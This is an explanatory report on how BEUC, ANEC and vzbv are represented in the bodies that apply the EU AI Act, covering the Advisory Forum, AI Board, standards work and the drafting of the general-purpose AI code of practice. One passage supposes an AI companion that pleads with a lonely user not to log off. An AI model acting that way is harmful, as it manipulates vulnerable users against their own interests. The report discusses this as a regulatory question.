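# BEUC and other consumer organisations on who is represented in the bodies that apply the EU AI Act

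## BEUC and the bodies that apply the AI Act

BEUC, the European Consumer Organisation, is a Brussels association that represents national consumer organisations before the EU institutions. It dates from 1962, has more than 40 member organisations and takes its initials from its French name, Bureau Européen des Unions de Consommateurs. BEUC lobbies the EU and is also partly funded by it. It is on the EU's register of interest representatives, and the letterhead of its press release of 26 March 2026, *Narrowed AI Act scope risks fragmentation and leaves major consumer risks unaddressed*, includes the line "Co-funded by the European Union". BEUC still criticises EU lawmakers in public, as the title of that release shows.

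Two other organisations work on the same questions. ANEC represents European consumers in the writing of technical standards. The German federation of consumer organisations, vzbv, publishes its own positions on AI law.

The AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, entered into force on 1 August 2024. It bans a short list of practices, sets detailed requirements for "high-risk" AI systems, requires companies to disclose certain uses of AI, and regulates general-purpose AI models, the large models on which chatbots and many other products run. The bans have applied since February 2025. The high-risk rules were due to apply in August 2026, but the AI Omnibus, an amending law adopted that July as the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), postponed them to December 2027 for the sensitive uses in the Act's Annex III and to August 2028 for AI in regulated products. Most duties fall on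 "providers", which develop a system and put it on the market, and "deployers", which use one professionally. Someone who uses a chatbot at home is neither. The definition of deployer excludes personal use, and the Act refers to the private user as an "affected person", according to the marked-up text in the law firm Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). Existing consumer protection law continues to apply alongside the Act.

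Much of what these duties mean in practice depends on guidelines, codes and technical standards that officials and experts write after the vote in Parliament. This is why BEUC and other consumer organisations are interested in who takes part in writing them.

### Who decides and who advises

Under the Act, the AI Office and the national authorities can make decisions that bind companies, while the AI Board, the Scientific Panel and the Advisory Forum give advice.

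The AI Office is part of the European Commission, and under the Act's definitions any reference to the Office means the Commission. The Office alone supervises general-purpose models. Since 2 August 2026 it has also been solely responsible for AI systems that a company builds on its own model, and for systems inside the very large online platforms and search engines, with exceptions such as AI in products under EU safety law. In those cases it can demand documents, enter business premises, take a system off the market and impose fines. Eduverse's *Artificial Intelligence Act (Regulation (EU) 2024/1689)* gives the maximum fines as €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover for banned practices and €15 million or 3% for most other breaches. This is a large shift for consumers because the companies that train the best-known models also sell the best-known chatbots.

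It is debatable whether such a supervisor should sit inside the Commission. In *A Robust Governance for the AI Act*, Novelli, Hacker and colleagues (2024) compared three designs: a Commission department, a separate EU agency, and a department working with one or more arm's-length agencies. They thought the mixed design was the most robust, but the AI Office is a Commission department.

National authorities handle most of the remaining systems. Each member state designates a notifying authority, which approves the bodies that certify AI systems, and a market surveillance authority, which checks systems on the market and can act against those that break the rules. Novelli and colleagues, who used Germany as their example, called the choice of authority uncertain but thought that states might choose an existing regulator over a new agency for convenience. Member states were late in designating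 these authorities, and the preamble to the Omnibus cites this delay as one reason for postponing the high-risk rules. Under Article 77, public bodies that enforce fundamental-rights law can obtain a company's AI documentation through the market surveillance authority. Private associations such as BEUC do not have that right.

The AI Board represents the governments of the member states. Each designates one representative for three years, renewable once, and one of these representatives chairs the Board. The AI Office attends without a vote, but it runs the secretariat and prepares the agenda. According to the European Commission's page on the Board, it discusses guidelines and draft implementing rules. It had met ten times by 18 November 2026. The Board describes itself in its rules of procedure as an "independent advisory group", but the Commission is legally required to take "utmost account"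 of its opinion when judging whether a code of practice is adequate.

The Scientific Panel has 60 experts, whom the Commission selected for their knowledge of general-purpose AI. According to the European Commission, most work in academia, no country has more than three, and all serve in a personal capacity for a renewable term of 24 months. They can alert the AI Office to systemic risks, and the Commission can then decide to place a model under stricter rules. A researcher with a background in consumer protection could join the Panel but could not speak for BEUC there.

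That leaves the Advisory Forum, the only one of the five designed for interest groups.

### Article 67 and the missing consumer seat

The Commission appoints the Forum's members. According to the European Commission's *Article 67* page, they must represent industry, start-ups, small and medium-sized enterprises (SMEs), civil society and academia, with a balance between commercial and non-commercial interests and, within the commercial group, between SMEs and larger firms.

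There is no equivalent rule within the non-commercial group. Universities, digital-rights campaigners, patients' associations and consumer organisations compete for the same places, and the Commission could meet every condition in the article without appointing any consumer organisations. Springlex's *Article 67 Advisory forum* reproduces Recital 150, a passage of the preamble that explains the article. The recital adds one group by name, the social partners (trade unions and employers' organisations), and does not mention consumers. Its list is open-ended, so consumer groups are eligible, but they have no reserved seat.

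Applicants also need "recognised expertise in the field of AI". This requirement does not depend on how many people an organisation represents, and it probably favours groups that can afford AI specialists.

Five members are permanent and need no selection: the EU's Fundamental Rights Agency, its cybersecurity agency ENISA, and three bodies that write technical standards, CEN, CENELEC and ETSI. Of the five, the Fundamental Rights Agency probably comes closest to representing the people on whom companies and authorities use AI, but it is an EU agency with its own mandate.

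The other members serve two years. The article's wording on extensions is clumsy, and the European Commission reads it as allowing one renewal. Members adopt their own rules of procedure and elect two co-chairs, again considering the balance of interests. The co-chairs serve two years, renewable once. Members must meet at least twice a year, may invite outside experts and stakeholders, and may set up sub-groups on particular questions. The first 174 appointed members began serving under these rules only in June 2026.

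The tightest limits on the Forum apply to its output. It can give opinions and other written advice when the Board or the Commission asks for them. Article 67 gives it no express right to issue an opinion unasked, and does not require the Commission to reply to the Forum's opinions or explain why it did not follow them. The only document the Forum must produce without being asked is its annual report, which must be public.

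### Ways in from outside

An organisation without a Forum seat can still approach the Board, but under Article 65 its access depends almost entirely on an invitation. According to the European Commission's *Article 65* page, the Board may invite other "authorities, bodies or experts" to meetings case by case, where the subject is relevant to them. It may also admit Forum representatives to sub-groups as observers "where appropriate". This permission directly follows a sentence about the additional sub-groups the Board may create, so on a narrow reading it does not cover the two standing sub-groups, one of which is where market surveillance authorities coordinate their work. A more ordinary route is through a member state's representative on the Board, who also serves as a contact point for stakeholders where the member state finds this appropriate. BEUC's members are national organisations,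 so they are well placed to use this route.

A company that follows a harmonised standard is presumed to meet the legal requirements the standard covers. Here the Act does require consultation. Before the Commission requests a standard from the standards organisations, it must consult the Board and "relevant stakeholders, including the advisory forum", under the text in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 40*. This duty covers only the request. The standards organisations then draft the standard, while Commission staff attend as counsellors and observers, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*. A presentation published by the Council of the EU lists consumers and NGOs among the participants in JTC 21, the joint CEN and CENELEC committee on AI, and mentions a task group on inclusiveness. Article 40 also requires participants in the process to "seek to" improve the balance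 of interests, but it sets no quota.

If the standards are not delivered, or don't adequately address fundamental rights, the Commission can write its own "common specifications". It must consult the Forum before the draft goes through a committee of member state representatives, as the European Commission's *Article 41* page shows. Article 41 names no other stakeholder. A seat on the Forum therefore matters most to a consumer organisation when the ordinary standards process has failed.

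The AI Act's provisions on participation are weakest for codes of practice. According to *Article 56* (artificialintelligenceact.eu), the AI Office "may invite" model providers and national authorities to take part in drawing up a code, while civil society organisations, industry and academia "may support the process". The Office and the Board should also aim for codes that take account of everyone concerned, including affected persons. The Office has gone further than this wording requires. Its call for a second code, the European Commission's *Participate in the drawing-up of the Code of Practice* (2025), invited civil society organisations to apply alongside AI providers. The Office could make its next call narrower without breaching Article 56.

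### An objection to a guideline on AI companions

Suppose the Commission publishes a draft guideline on AI companions, which are chatbots designed for personal, relationship-like conversation. Under the draft, a companion that pleads with a lonely user not to log off does not, for that reason alone, fall under the Act's ban on manipulative practices. A consumer group disagrees with this interpretation.

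The invented draft reflects a real uncertainty. Negreiro and Anaç (2026), writing for the European Parliament's research service, found that the EU has no legal framework specific to AI companions, though the AI Act may cover them. Roeingh (2026) points out in *Europe Wants to Regulate AI Friends. But How Do You Curb Dependency?* that nobody wrote the ban with such relationships in mind. The group would already have evidence, because a Sciences Po law clinic tested Replika, Character AI and Snapchat's My AI for BEUC's *Risks and Rights in Artificial Companionship* (2026). The guideline would matter because, under the amended Article 99, member states must take the Commission's guidelines into account when they set and apply penalties.

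The group would begin with the public consultation, if there is one. In May 2026 the Commission opened draft guidelines on the Act's transparency duties for comment until 3 June, as PubAffairs Bruxelles' *Commission opens consultation on draft guidelines for AI transparency obligations* reported. But the amended Article 96, on how the Commission issues guidelines, requires it only to involve the Board and to pay particular attention to smaller companies, local public authorities and the sectors most affected. That list includes neither consumers nor the Forum. If the group objects to a guideline, the Commission can still publish it unchanged.

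If the group had a seat on the Forum, it could raise the matter in a plenary meeting or press for a sub-group on companions. The Forum could give a formal opinion only if the Board or the Commission requested one, and the Commission could disregard it. Without a seat, the group would first have to persuade the Forum to invite it.

The objection has a better chance through the Board, because the Commission has to involve it. A national consumer organisation could take the objection to its government's representative and ask them to raise it when the Board discusses the draft. If enough governments agreed, the Commission would find it awkward to ignore them. Legally, though, the Board would still only be advising the Commission, and the consumer organisation would have given its advice to just one of the Board's members.

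The group has no formal way to put the case to the Scientific Panel. It could send its test results to individual experts, but those experts work on general-purpose models and systemic risk, and the AI Office would decide what to do about any alert from them. Joining the work on a code or a standard would let the group influence that document, but it would not change the guideline.

Only a dispute over an actual product leads to a binding outcome. Under Article 85, an affected user can complain to a market surveillance authority, and the group could help her. If the companion runs on its maker's own model, or inside a very large platform, the AI Office handles the case. It may use its investigative powers after a complaint, but it doesn't have to. When a national authority asks the Office to look into a suspected breach, the Office must state within four months whether it will act, or give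 its reasons for not acting. The rules on the Office's powers set no such deadline for answering the user or the group helping her.

Consumer organisations can also go to court, outside the five bodies. The AI Act amended the EU's 2020 directive on representative actions, which lets approved consumer organisations sue on behalf of many consumers at once, and that amendment has applied since 27 July 2026. A judge in such a case could read the ban more strictly than the Commission had. But by then the companion would have been on the market for some time, and the group would need the money and evidence for a lawsuit.

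## What consumer organisations asked for while the law was written, 2021 to 2024

Ursula Pachl, then BEUC's deputy director general, held its seat on the High-Level Expert Group on AI, which the Commission set up in 2018 to advise on its AI strategy. ANEC was also a member. By the end, the group had 50 experts, of whom 23 came from industry, 17 from academia, six from civil society and four from public authorities (Breton, 2022, *Answer given by Mr Breton on behalf of the European Commission*). A journalistic investigation, *How Big Tech dominates EU's AI ethics group*, counted 26 business representatives among 56 members. The totals probably differ because members left and the Commission replaced some of them.

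The group did influence the law. Its ethics guidelines listed seven requirements for trustworthy AI, as the European Commission notes. ANEC (2021) found that most of them appeared in the proposed AI Act as duties for high-risk systems. ANEC regretted that the proposal did not expressly include the requirement of inclusivity, non-discrimination and fairness, arguably the one of most interest to consumers.

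### The powers BEUC wanted in 2021

The Commission published its proposal on 21 April 2021. BEUC's fullest response is *Regulating AI to Protect the Consumer*, a position paper of 7 October 2021.

The proposed AI Board would have brought together the national supervisory authorities and the European Data Protection Supervisor, with the Commission as chair. BEUC thought the Board's autonomy and powers looked limited. Its only recommendation in the chapter on the Board was that the Board should make sure market surveillance authorities actively cooperate in enforcement. It did not ask for a consumer seat or observer status on the Board. BEUC also wanted the Commission to designate a body of technical experts to help national authorities with difficult investigations, but did not ask for a place on it.

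BEUC was mainly worried that authorities would duplicate each other's work or do nothing. Two of them could investigate the same system without knowing it, so BEUC wanted any authority that opened an investigation to tell the others through the Board. It also wanted the Commission to be able to start an evaluation itself if a system affected consumers in several countries and no authority acted.

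BEUC asked lawmakers to give consumer organisations the legal power to see the documentation that AI providers must produce under the Act and to request an ad hoc audit from the authority. Where there were reasonable signs of significant harm, civil society organisations should also be able to request an evaluation by a notified body, an independent certifier that a member state has approved. They should be able to represent individual consumers, and to complain "in the general interest" without a mandate from any particular person. BEUC also wanted the Act brought under the directive on representative actions, so that consumer organisations could sue to stop an illegal practice or win compensation.

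These powers make most sense together. Suppose a consumer organisation suspects that a credit-scoring system penalises people from certain postcodes. A rejected applicant usually can't tell why the bank turned her down, so there may be no victim who knows enough to complain. Under BEUC's proposals, the organisation could have read the provider's documents, asked for an audit, complained in its own name and then gone to court on behalf of everyone affected. Without the first two powers, it would have to find the evidence by other means.

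The German federation vzbv had made a more detailed proposal for audits two months earlier, in *Artificial intelligence needs real world regulation* (2021). It asked that human-rights, labour, consumer and environmental organisations with the necessary expertise be able to request audits of high-risk systems by notified bodies. Providers would have to give the auditor access to their data and records, and could not cite trade secrets to withhold information. The auditor would publish a report.

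Both organisations also wanted outside assessment of every high-risk system before it reached the market, whereas the Commission had proposed self-assessment for most of them. vzbv cited a survey in which 85% of German consumers wanted independent auditors to check AI systems first, but the survey came from TÜV-Verband, the association of Germany's technical inspection companies. BEUC relied on a product-safety survey by the International Federation of Inspection Agencies. The members of both associations sell such checks, which weakens the surveys as evidence. BEUC argued more persuasively that self-assessment creates a conflict of interest, because the company that judges whether a system complies also wants to sell it quickly.

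vzbv had its own experience with collective actions. It had settled more than half of its legal actions out of court, and its case against Volkswagen had led to an €830 million settlement for German consumers.

### ANEC and BEUC on standards

ANEC and BEUC wrote the 2021 paper's chapter on standards together. It contains BEUC's clearest request for participation.

Their argument begins with the legal presumption that a system complies if it follows a harmonised standard. Under Article 40 of the proposal, anyone who disputed this would have to prove that the system did not comply. Under Article 43, a provider that applied harmonised standards could also assess its own system. Standards are voluntary, but these two advantages would give most companies good reason to use them.

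The organisations that write the standards are private, and ANEC and BEUC described them as essentially driven by industry. National delegations make the decisions, and consumer groups often lack the money and expertise to influence their own country's delegation. Industry was also pressing European standards bodies to adopt international standards. Consumers have even less of a voice at the international level, and ANEC and BEUC noted that countries that do not share European values participate strongly there.

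This matters more because AI standards go beyond technical details. The proposal required providers to examine their data for "possible biases" but did not specify which biases were unlawful, leaving that to the people writing the standard. In credit scoring, for example, a standard could require a system to approve the same share of applicants from every group, or to apply the same risk threshold to everyone. If default rates differ between the groups, the two rules will usually lead to different decisions. Engineers can implement either rule, but choosing between them means deciding what counts as unfair treatment.

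ANEC and BEUC concluded that lawmakers were delegating decisions about fundamental rights to the Commission, which was in turn delegating them to private bodies. They cited an Advocate General at the EU's Court of Justice, who had called standardisation a "legislative delegation in favour of a private standardisation body". But in a footnote they noted that the same opinion also stressed the Commission's role in initiating, managing and monitoring the work, and that a harmonised standard has legal effects only once the Commission has published its reference in the EU's Official Journal. The Commission can therefore refuse to publish the reference of a standard it considers inadequate, though it would then have no standard to offer companies.

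ANEC and BEUC wanted standards to deal only with technical matters, and the Act itself to contain more detailed rules on discrimination and other rights. They said consumer organisations "must be systematically involved in standardisation", with political and financial support from public authorities and new articles in the Act to provide for it. They did not specify a number of seats or a vote. They also called on public authorities, which had withdrawn from much of the standardisation work, to take part again.

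The practical case for standards is good, because a developer who reads in a law that data must be free of certain biases still needs to know what to measure and how. ANEC and BEUC accepted that harmonised standards had been key to the single market for goods. DIGITALEUROPE (2023), a trade association of technology companies, asked for a 48-month transition, partly so that standards would be ready before the rules applied. In its own paper of July 2021, ANEC was more positive about standards than in the joint chapter. It argued that standards could be used to build principles such as privacy into a product at the design stage, if their provisions were clear and other people could replicate the results. It admitted that this might be particularly hard for the sensitive uses in Annex III.

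The credit example suggests that the first part of the remedy would be difficult to carry out, because a technical choice can also be a choice about rights. Parliament could settle some of these questions in the law, but not all of them. That strengthens the case for the second part, because if standards will contain value judgements anyway, it matters more who takes part when experts make them.

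The consumer organisations disagreed about what should happen if no adequate standard existed. ANEC supported the Commission's proposed power to write "common specifications", because the standards organisations can refuse a request. It also wanted wide consultation on the drafts. vzbv considered such specifications insufficient and preferred established standards as the basis for assessment, even though it doubted that any standard could detect subtle discrimination.

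### Parliament's AI Office and the 2023 negotiations

In June 2023 the European Parliament proposed replacing the AI Board with an AI Office, an independent EU body outside the Commission with its own legal personality. Under the amendments, available on EUR-Lex, only national authorities would have had a vote on the Office's management board. The Commission and the EU's data protection supervisor, cybersecurity agency and Fundamental Rights Agency would have attended without a vote. The Office would also have had to consult an advisory forum of stakeholders every quarter and publish the results.

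The mid-2023 proposal was therefore better for consumer organisations than the Forum they eventually got, which has to meet only twice a year. There is little sign that they campaigned for the earlier proposal in the trilogue, the negotiations in which Parliament, the Council and the Commission agree on a final text.

vzbv's *Recommendations to Improve the AI Act* (2023), published that July, supported many of Parliament's amendments but took no position on the structure of the AI Office or on the forum. vzbv did ask for participation elsewhere. Parliament wanted organisations that use high-risk systems to assess the effects on fundamental rights and to involve representatives of the people affected. vzbv objected that, on the consumer side, the proposal provided only for public consumer protection agencies, and asked for consumer and other civil society organisations to be included. It also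 wanted criteria to ensure that the experts who assess the risks of large AI models had no ties to industry.

BEUC published its own trilogue paper, *AI and Generative AI*, on 25 July 2023. Mangin, in *AI Act, BEUC wants European Parliament's approach to prevail in interinstitutional negotiations*, reported that BEUC preferred Parliament's text on trustworthy AI, high-risk uses, users' rights and redress, fundamental rights assessments and generative AI. Mangin's list included neither the Office nor the forum, though a short news report could have left out a minor recommendation.

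BEUC's letter to policymakers of 2 October, *AI Act* (2023), is clearer evidence of its priorities. It covered four subjects: the classification of high-risk systems, emotion recognition, generative AI and consumer rights. BEUC asked for a right to complain to an authority, collective redress, information about the use of high-risk systems, explanations of individual decisions, and a right to take an authority to court if it failed in its duties. The letter did not mention the Office or the forum. DIGITALEUROPE did ask that month for a central body in "continuous engagement with industry and civil society".

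BEUC probably judged the design of an advisory forum less urgent than securing the right to sue or preventing a large loophole in the high-risk rules. The Council and Parliament both wanted exceptions that would let some companies treat their own systems as not high-risk, and BEUC had signed an open letter against this with more than 100 other organisations.

Digital-rights groups ran a parallel campaign. In *EU Trilogues* (2023), a statement drafted by European Digital Rights, Access Now and 11 other groups, about 150 organisations called for public interest organisations to have the right to lodge complaints of their own. BEUC had made the same demand in 2021, but it did not sign this statement, and nor did ANEC or vzbv.

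### What the final Act granted

The table compares the main demands with the Act as adopted in 2024.

| Demand | Who asked | Result in the Act |
|---|---|---|
| Consumers can complain to an authority | BEUC, vzbv | Granted (Article 85) |
| Organisations can complain without a mandate | BEUC | Granted (Article 85) |
| Collective court actions | BEUC, vzbv | Granted (Article 110) |
| Explanation of individual decisions | BEUC, vzbv | Partly granted: most Annex III systems only (Article 86) |
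| The Board makes authorities cooperate | BEUC | Partly granted: it can support joint work if they agree (Article 66) |
| Systematic consumer involvement in standards | BEUC with ANEC | Partly granted: a general aim of balance, no guaranteed place (Article 40) |
| Wide consultation on common specifications | ANEC | Partly granted: the Commission must consult the Forum (Article 41) |
| Outside assessment of all high-risk systems | BEUC, vzbv | Mostly refused: providers assess most Annex III systems themselves (Article 43) |
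| Consumer groups take part in fundamental rights assessments | vzbv | Refused as a duty; Recital 96 only suggests it |
| Access to providers' documentation | BEUC | Refused: Article 77 covers public bodies only |
| Audits or evaluations on request | BEUC, vzbv | Refused |
| A specific right to sue an inactive authority | BEUC, vzbv | Refused |

Article 85 improves on Parliament's version by widening who can complain, though it is worse in another respect. Parliament's amendment (text on EUR-Lex) gave the right to complain to individuals and groups of individuals, about systems "relating to" them. The final article gives it to "any natural or legal person" with grounds to think that someone has broken the Act. A consumer organisation is a legal person, so it can complain in its own name without first finding a victim.

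But Parliament's text would also have required the authority to tell complainants about the progress and outcome of their case, and would have let them go to court if they heard nothing for three months. The final article lets more people complain than Parliament's text would have, but gives them less power to make an authority act. Authorities must take complaints into account in their market surveillance and handle them under their own procedures. BEUC had wanted a consumer complaint to be sufficient reason to open an investigation, and a six-month limit on the evaluation that followed, but the final article includes neither.

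Lawmakers also made it easier for consumer organisations to act on evidence than to obtain it. Under the EU's directive on representative actions, a court can order a company to disclose evidence, but the organisation must first present the evidence reasonably available to it. Without access to documentation or audits, it will often have to gather this evidence by testing products, as a university law clinic later did with AI companions for BEUC.

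On standards, the lawmakers partly addressed the example ANEC and BEUC had raised. Article 10 now requires providers to look for biases that could affect health and safety, harm fundamental rights or lead to discrimination that EU law prohibits. This is more precise than the earlier wording, "possible biases", but it leaves the choice of measurements to the standard or the provider.

On 9 December 2023, just after negotiators reached a political agreement, BEUC called the result "underwhelming" in *EU rules on AI lack punch to sufficiently protect consumers* (2023). It welcomed the right to complain and collective redress, but criticised the law for not requiring independent third-party audits of the models behind systems like ChatGPT. Pachl complained of "an over-reliance on companies' goodwill to self-regulate". BEUC's public criticism concerned the rules for companies, and it did not object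 to placing the AI Office inside the Commission or to the limits on the Forum.

### The letter on independent authorities

By mid-2024 member states were starting to choose the authorities that would receive these complaints. On 25 June BEUC sent a letter, *Need for independent national market surveillance authorities under the AI Act* (2024), to Roberto Viola, the head of the Commission's digital department, on behalf of 34 organisations. The signatories included vzbv and other national consumer groups, as well as Amnesty International, Access Now and European Digital Rights, but not ANEC.

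In 2021 BEUC had worried about the authorities' money and expertise. It now feared that some would be too close to their governments. Its first example was Denmark's Agency for Digital Government, which also carries out the government's policy on digitalising the public sector. Such an agency could end up supervising AI systems whose use it had promoted. BEUC also named two Italian agencies, one for digital policy and one for cybersecurity. For the cybersecurity agency, it cited a picture of the agency's head at a rally of the governing party, which is weaker evidence than a conflict between an agency's official tasks.

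BEUC asked the Commission to tell all member states that their AI authorities must be free from government instructions and from political and corporate pressure. It based this on Article 70, which requires national authorities to use their powers "independently, impartially and without bias", and called the article "very clear". The article is less clear than that, because it does not mention instructions. Parliament's proposal for the AI Office would have required that its director neither "seek nor take instructions from any government", as the text on EUR-Lex shows, and the EU's data protection regulation has a similar rule for data protection authorities. Under Article 70, a government could argue that an agency within a ministry complies as long as it decides individual cases impartially, and BEUC itself accepted that authorities under other product safety laws may belong to ministries.

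It treated AI differently because governments are competing to attract AI companies and want to use the technology themselves. An authority under a minister's control might hesitate to act against a company the minister wants to attract, or against a system the ministry has bought.

Organisations with no seat on the AI Board would find that hesitation hard to overcome. The authority decides how far to pursue their complaints, and if it drops a case for political reasons, the organisation that complained may never learn why.

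## Who had access when the code, guidelines and standards were written

On 30 July 2024, five weeks after BEUC sent its letter about independent authorities, the AI Office invited outsiders to help draft the first code of practice for general-purpose AI models. The code is voluntary, but a company that signs it can use it to show that it complies with the Act. According to the European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice now available* (2025), signatories also get less paperwork and more legal certainty.

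With no appointed members yet on the Advisory Forum, consumer organisations depended on whatever openings the AI Office and the standards bodies gave them.

### Drafting the code

The AI Office chose 13 independent experts to write the code, including the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and the former MEP Marietje Schaake. They led four working groups. Nearly 1,000 participants joined the opening plenary on 30 September 2024, according to the European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*. Participants could comment on each draft in online meetings or send written comments within two weeks.

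The experts published a first draft in November, a second on 19 December and a third on 11 March 2025. They missed their deadline of 2 May and delivered the final version on 10 July. Its chapters on transparency and copyright apply to all providers of general-purpose models, while the chapter on safety and security applies only to providers of the most advanced ones.

Model providers also met the chairs in separate workshops. The first took place on 23 October 2024, and the Commission scheduled the fourth for the week of 24 March 2025. Civil society organisations had one workshop of their own, on 24 March.

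### BEUC's response to the third draft

BEUC had contributed to the code since September 2024 and had commented on the earlier drafts. Its *Feedback to third draft of the AI Act's Code of Practice* (2025), published on 1 April, was more positive about the process than about the text. BEUC praised the chairs and vice-chairs for being open and constructive, and said it was grateful for the civil society workshop. It also welcomed a rule that companies must keep the Model Form, in which they document a model, for ten years after withdrawing that model.

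BEUC said the draft had "significant shortcomings" that would harm consumers, and that the Act had left the experts ample room to protect people better. It focused on transparency and the list of systemic risks, partly because it accepted that the final version was unlikely to change much.

Providers of the most advanced models must assess and reduce systemic risks. The third draft of the Code of Practice listed risks that all these providers had to address and, separately, risks for "potential consideration". The Center for Democracy and Technology (CDT), a digital-rights organisation, pointed out in *Third Draft of the GPAI Code of Practice Misses the Mark* (2025) that harmful bias, discrimination and loss of privacy were missing from the compulsory list.

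Suppose a model gives worse financial advice to people with foreign-sounding names. Under the third draft, its provider had to examine that risk only if it was reasonably foreseeable and specific to the model's "high-impact capabilities". Weaker models can be biased too, so the provider could argue that the risk was not specific to its advanced model. A bank that built an advice service on the model would then have to find the problem itself.

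The final code moved some way towards the critics' position. Under its safety chapter, providers are to consider risks to fundamental rights when they identify systemic risks. But only four risks are compulsory for every provider of an advanced model: loss of control, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats. Discrimination is still not one of them. In its paper *The EU GPAI Code of Practice*, the human-rights group WITNESS nevertheless welcomed a clearer and broader approach to systemic risk.

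There was less progress on transparency. Andrews explained in *European Commission receives final version of General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* that providers must fill in a documentation form, but need to show the information meant for regulators only when the AI Office or a national authority asks for it. A group of MEPs complained that the Commission had allowed measures on public transparency to be removed at the last minute. One of them, Brando Benifei, who had helped to negotiate the Act, also said that they had secured important provisions on fundamental rights.

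BEUC's part in these changes is hard to establish. The experts took its comments and invited it to a workshop, but the workshop came six days before the last deadline for comments, and other groups were pressing for changes to the same list. CDT's *Civil society's urgent warning*, a letter to Commission Executive Vice-President Henna Virkkunen, asked for fundamental rights and child protection to go back on the compulsory list. Its signatories included the Ada Lovelace Institute and ARTICLE 19, but not BEUC. The MEPs who had negotiated the Act also objected to the draft, and probably had more influence on the Commission than any of these organisations.

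### The evidence of privileged access

The most detailed criticism of the drafting process came at the end of April 2025 from Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl, two groups that monitor lobbying. Their joint investigation, *Coded for Privileged Access*, is based on confidential lobbying papers and interviews with participants.

Fifteen of the companies on the reported list for the provider workshops, nearly half, were from the US. The other 350 or so organisations could not attend, and sources told the investigators that they never received the minutes, despite a commitment to share them. In the meetings open to everyone, participants submitted questions in advance through an online tool and voted on them. The AI Office normally considered the top ten. Participants could not unmute themselves, and sometimes had to apply to speak about a document before they had seen it.

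These rules were especially hard for organisations with one or two people following the whole process. Chatham House's *The EU's new AI code of practice has its critics* (2025) noted that even some groups that praised the process as inclusive found its speed and technical demands a barrier.

Dinah van der Geest of ARTICLE 19 complained that civil society got only one workshop, at the end, when the organisers said that only minor changes were still possible. BEUC accepted this constraint but was grateful for the workshop.

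The investigators' best evidence of actual influence concerns discrimination. Google and Microsoft used identical wording in their lobbying papers to ask for "large-scale, illegal discrimination" to become an optional risk, and the third draft made it one. This shows that the companies coordinated and got what they wanted, but not that the workshops were the reason. The companies had sent the papers to national governments, which had their own access through the AI Board. The experts may also have accepted the argument that discrimination is easier to deal with in a finished product than in the underlying model.

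The investigators also found that the consultants who helped the AI Office run the process had ties to model providers. One of them, Wavestone, received a Microsoft partner award while supporting the Office. The investigators' sources said the consultants reviewed or summarised written comments for the experts, so their independence mattered. Christoph Demmke, a professor of public management, told the investigators that such ties are not automatically a conflict of interest.

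Complaints continued after the third draft. In June, *How US Firms Are Weakening the EU AI Code of Practice* (Nemitz and Oueslati, 2025) accused the Commission of giving a few leading US companies privileged access. The MEPs who criticised the final code said most providers had reportedly received its full text, while Parliament had not been consulted on significant changes.

BEUC did not make this accusation when it published its feedback, and the April investigation does not mention BEUC.

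The Commission denied any "structural favouring". Its spokesperson Thomas Regnier said that everyone had the same opportunity to take part "through the same channels" (Kroet, 2025, *Big Tech watered down AI Code of Practice*). That is hard to reconcile with the Commission's own description of the process, in which providers had workshops in addition to the plenary.

The Commission made a better argument on the same page, where it called providers the "main addressees" of the code. They will have to carry out its measures, and they know things about testing large models that a consumer organisation does not. Jimmy Farrell of the think tank Pour Demain thought the arrangement could be seen as a compromise, since the Act did not oblige the AI Office to include civil society at all. But the AI Office's need for technical advice does not explain why other participants did not get the minutes of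 the meetings where providers gave it.

Industry was also dissatisfied. Google complained in January 2025 that other participants heavily outnumbered model developers. On the day the final code appeared, CCIA Europe, a technology trade association, said the code still placed a "disproportionate burden" on providers. It objected to the rules on external evaluations, said the copyright section had become worse, and argued that companies that signed would be at a disadvantage to those that did not.

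CCIA Europe's complaint is good evidence that providers did not get everything they asked for. But it does little to show whether they had better access than others, because a company can attend every workshop and still dislike the result.

Even with equal access, providers would still have had an advantage, because the code is voluntary and depended on their signatures. Meta's top lobbyist had said the company would not sign without significant changes. BEUC could not make a comparable threat. Reporters Without Borders walked out, but the code could go ahead without it.

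### Guidelines and the signatory taskforce

In spring 2025 the Commission held a public consultation on its guidelines on general-purpose AI models, which explain who has to follow the rules the code covers. A company with a large policy team can answer more consultations, in more detail, and follow up with officials afterwards, even though the formal terms are the same for BEUC and Google.

Since the code was published, the companies that signed it have also discussed its application with the AI Office in a taskforce. BEUC does not develop models, so it cannot sign the code and join as a member. Questions about what the code means in practice can therefore come up first in a group without consumer representatives.

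### ANEC in the standards committee

Consumers have a more secure position in the work on technical standards. EU law gives a recognised role to the consumer organisation ANEC and to three organisations that represent workers, small businesses and the environment. ANEC may send a representative to any CEN or CENELEC committee or working group and give an opinion on draft standards, according to its *Ongoing and past projects*. Unlike the national standards bodies, it has no vote.

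ANEC has used this right extensively. The European Commission said in its February 2026 reply to the European Ombudsman that ANEC had experts in all the working groups of JTC 21, the joint committee on AI. The European Trade Union Confederation reported in its *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter 8* (2025) that ANEC's Cezara Popovici had become co-chair of the committee's task group on inclusiveness. The EU gives ANEC an average of €1.37 million a year, but that has to cover its work on all standards, not only those for AI.

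On standards, BEUC mostly works through ANEC. The two ran a project from 2022 to 2024 to bring consumer interests into AI standards. In *For a standardisation governance act* (2024), they called the European standards system "ill-equipped" for the risks of AI and asked for changes to the regulation that governs that system.

In April 2025 ANEC also started a task force of nine consumer experts from eight countries, with money from the European AI & Society Fund. This is a sensible use of a small budget, because experts who join their national committees can help shape the positions the national bodies vote on. ANEC later ran a training session on fundamental rights and planned a checklist for civil society groups to use when commenting on draft standards.

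It is hard to say how many people are involved in JTC 21. Corporate Europe Observatory's *Bias baked in* (2025) identified 143 people who said they were involved or whom others described as involved. Of these, 54 represented companies and 24 represented consultancies, together 55% of the total. Another 23 came from academia and think tanks, and 13, or 9%, came from civil society. Civil society made up 4% of the French national committee and had two of the 89 members of the British one.

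The group found most of these people on LinkedIn. Consultants have a business reason to advertise such work there and public officials do not, so the method may overstate the corporate share. The list was also incomplete. The European Commission put the number of registered experts at more than 200 in its *Response to Corporate Europe Observatory (CEO)* (2025), though it agreed that industry had the majority.

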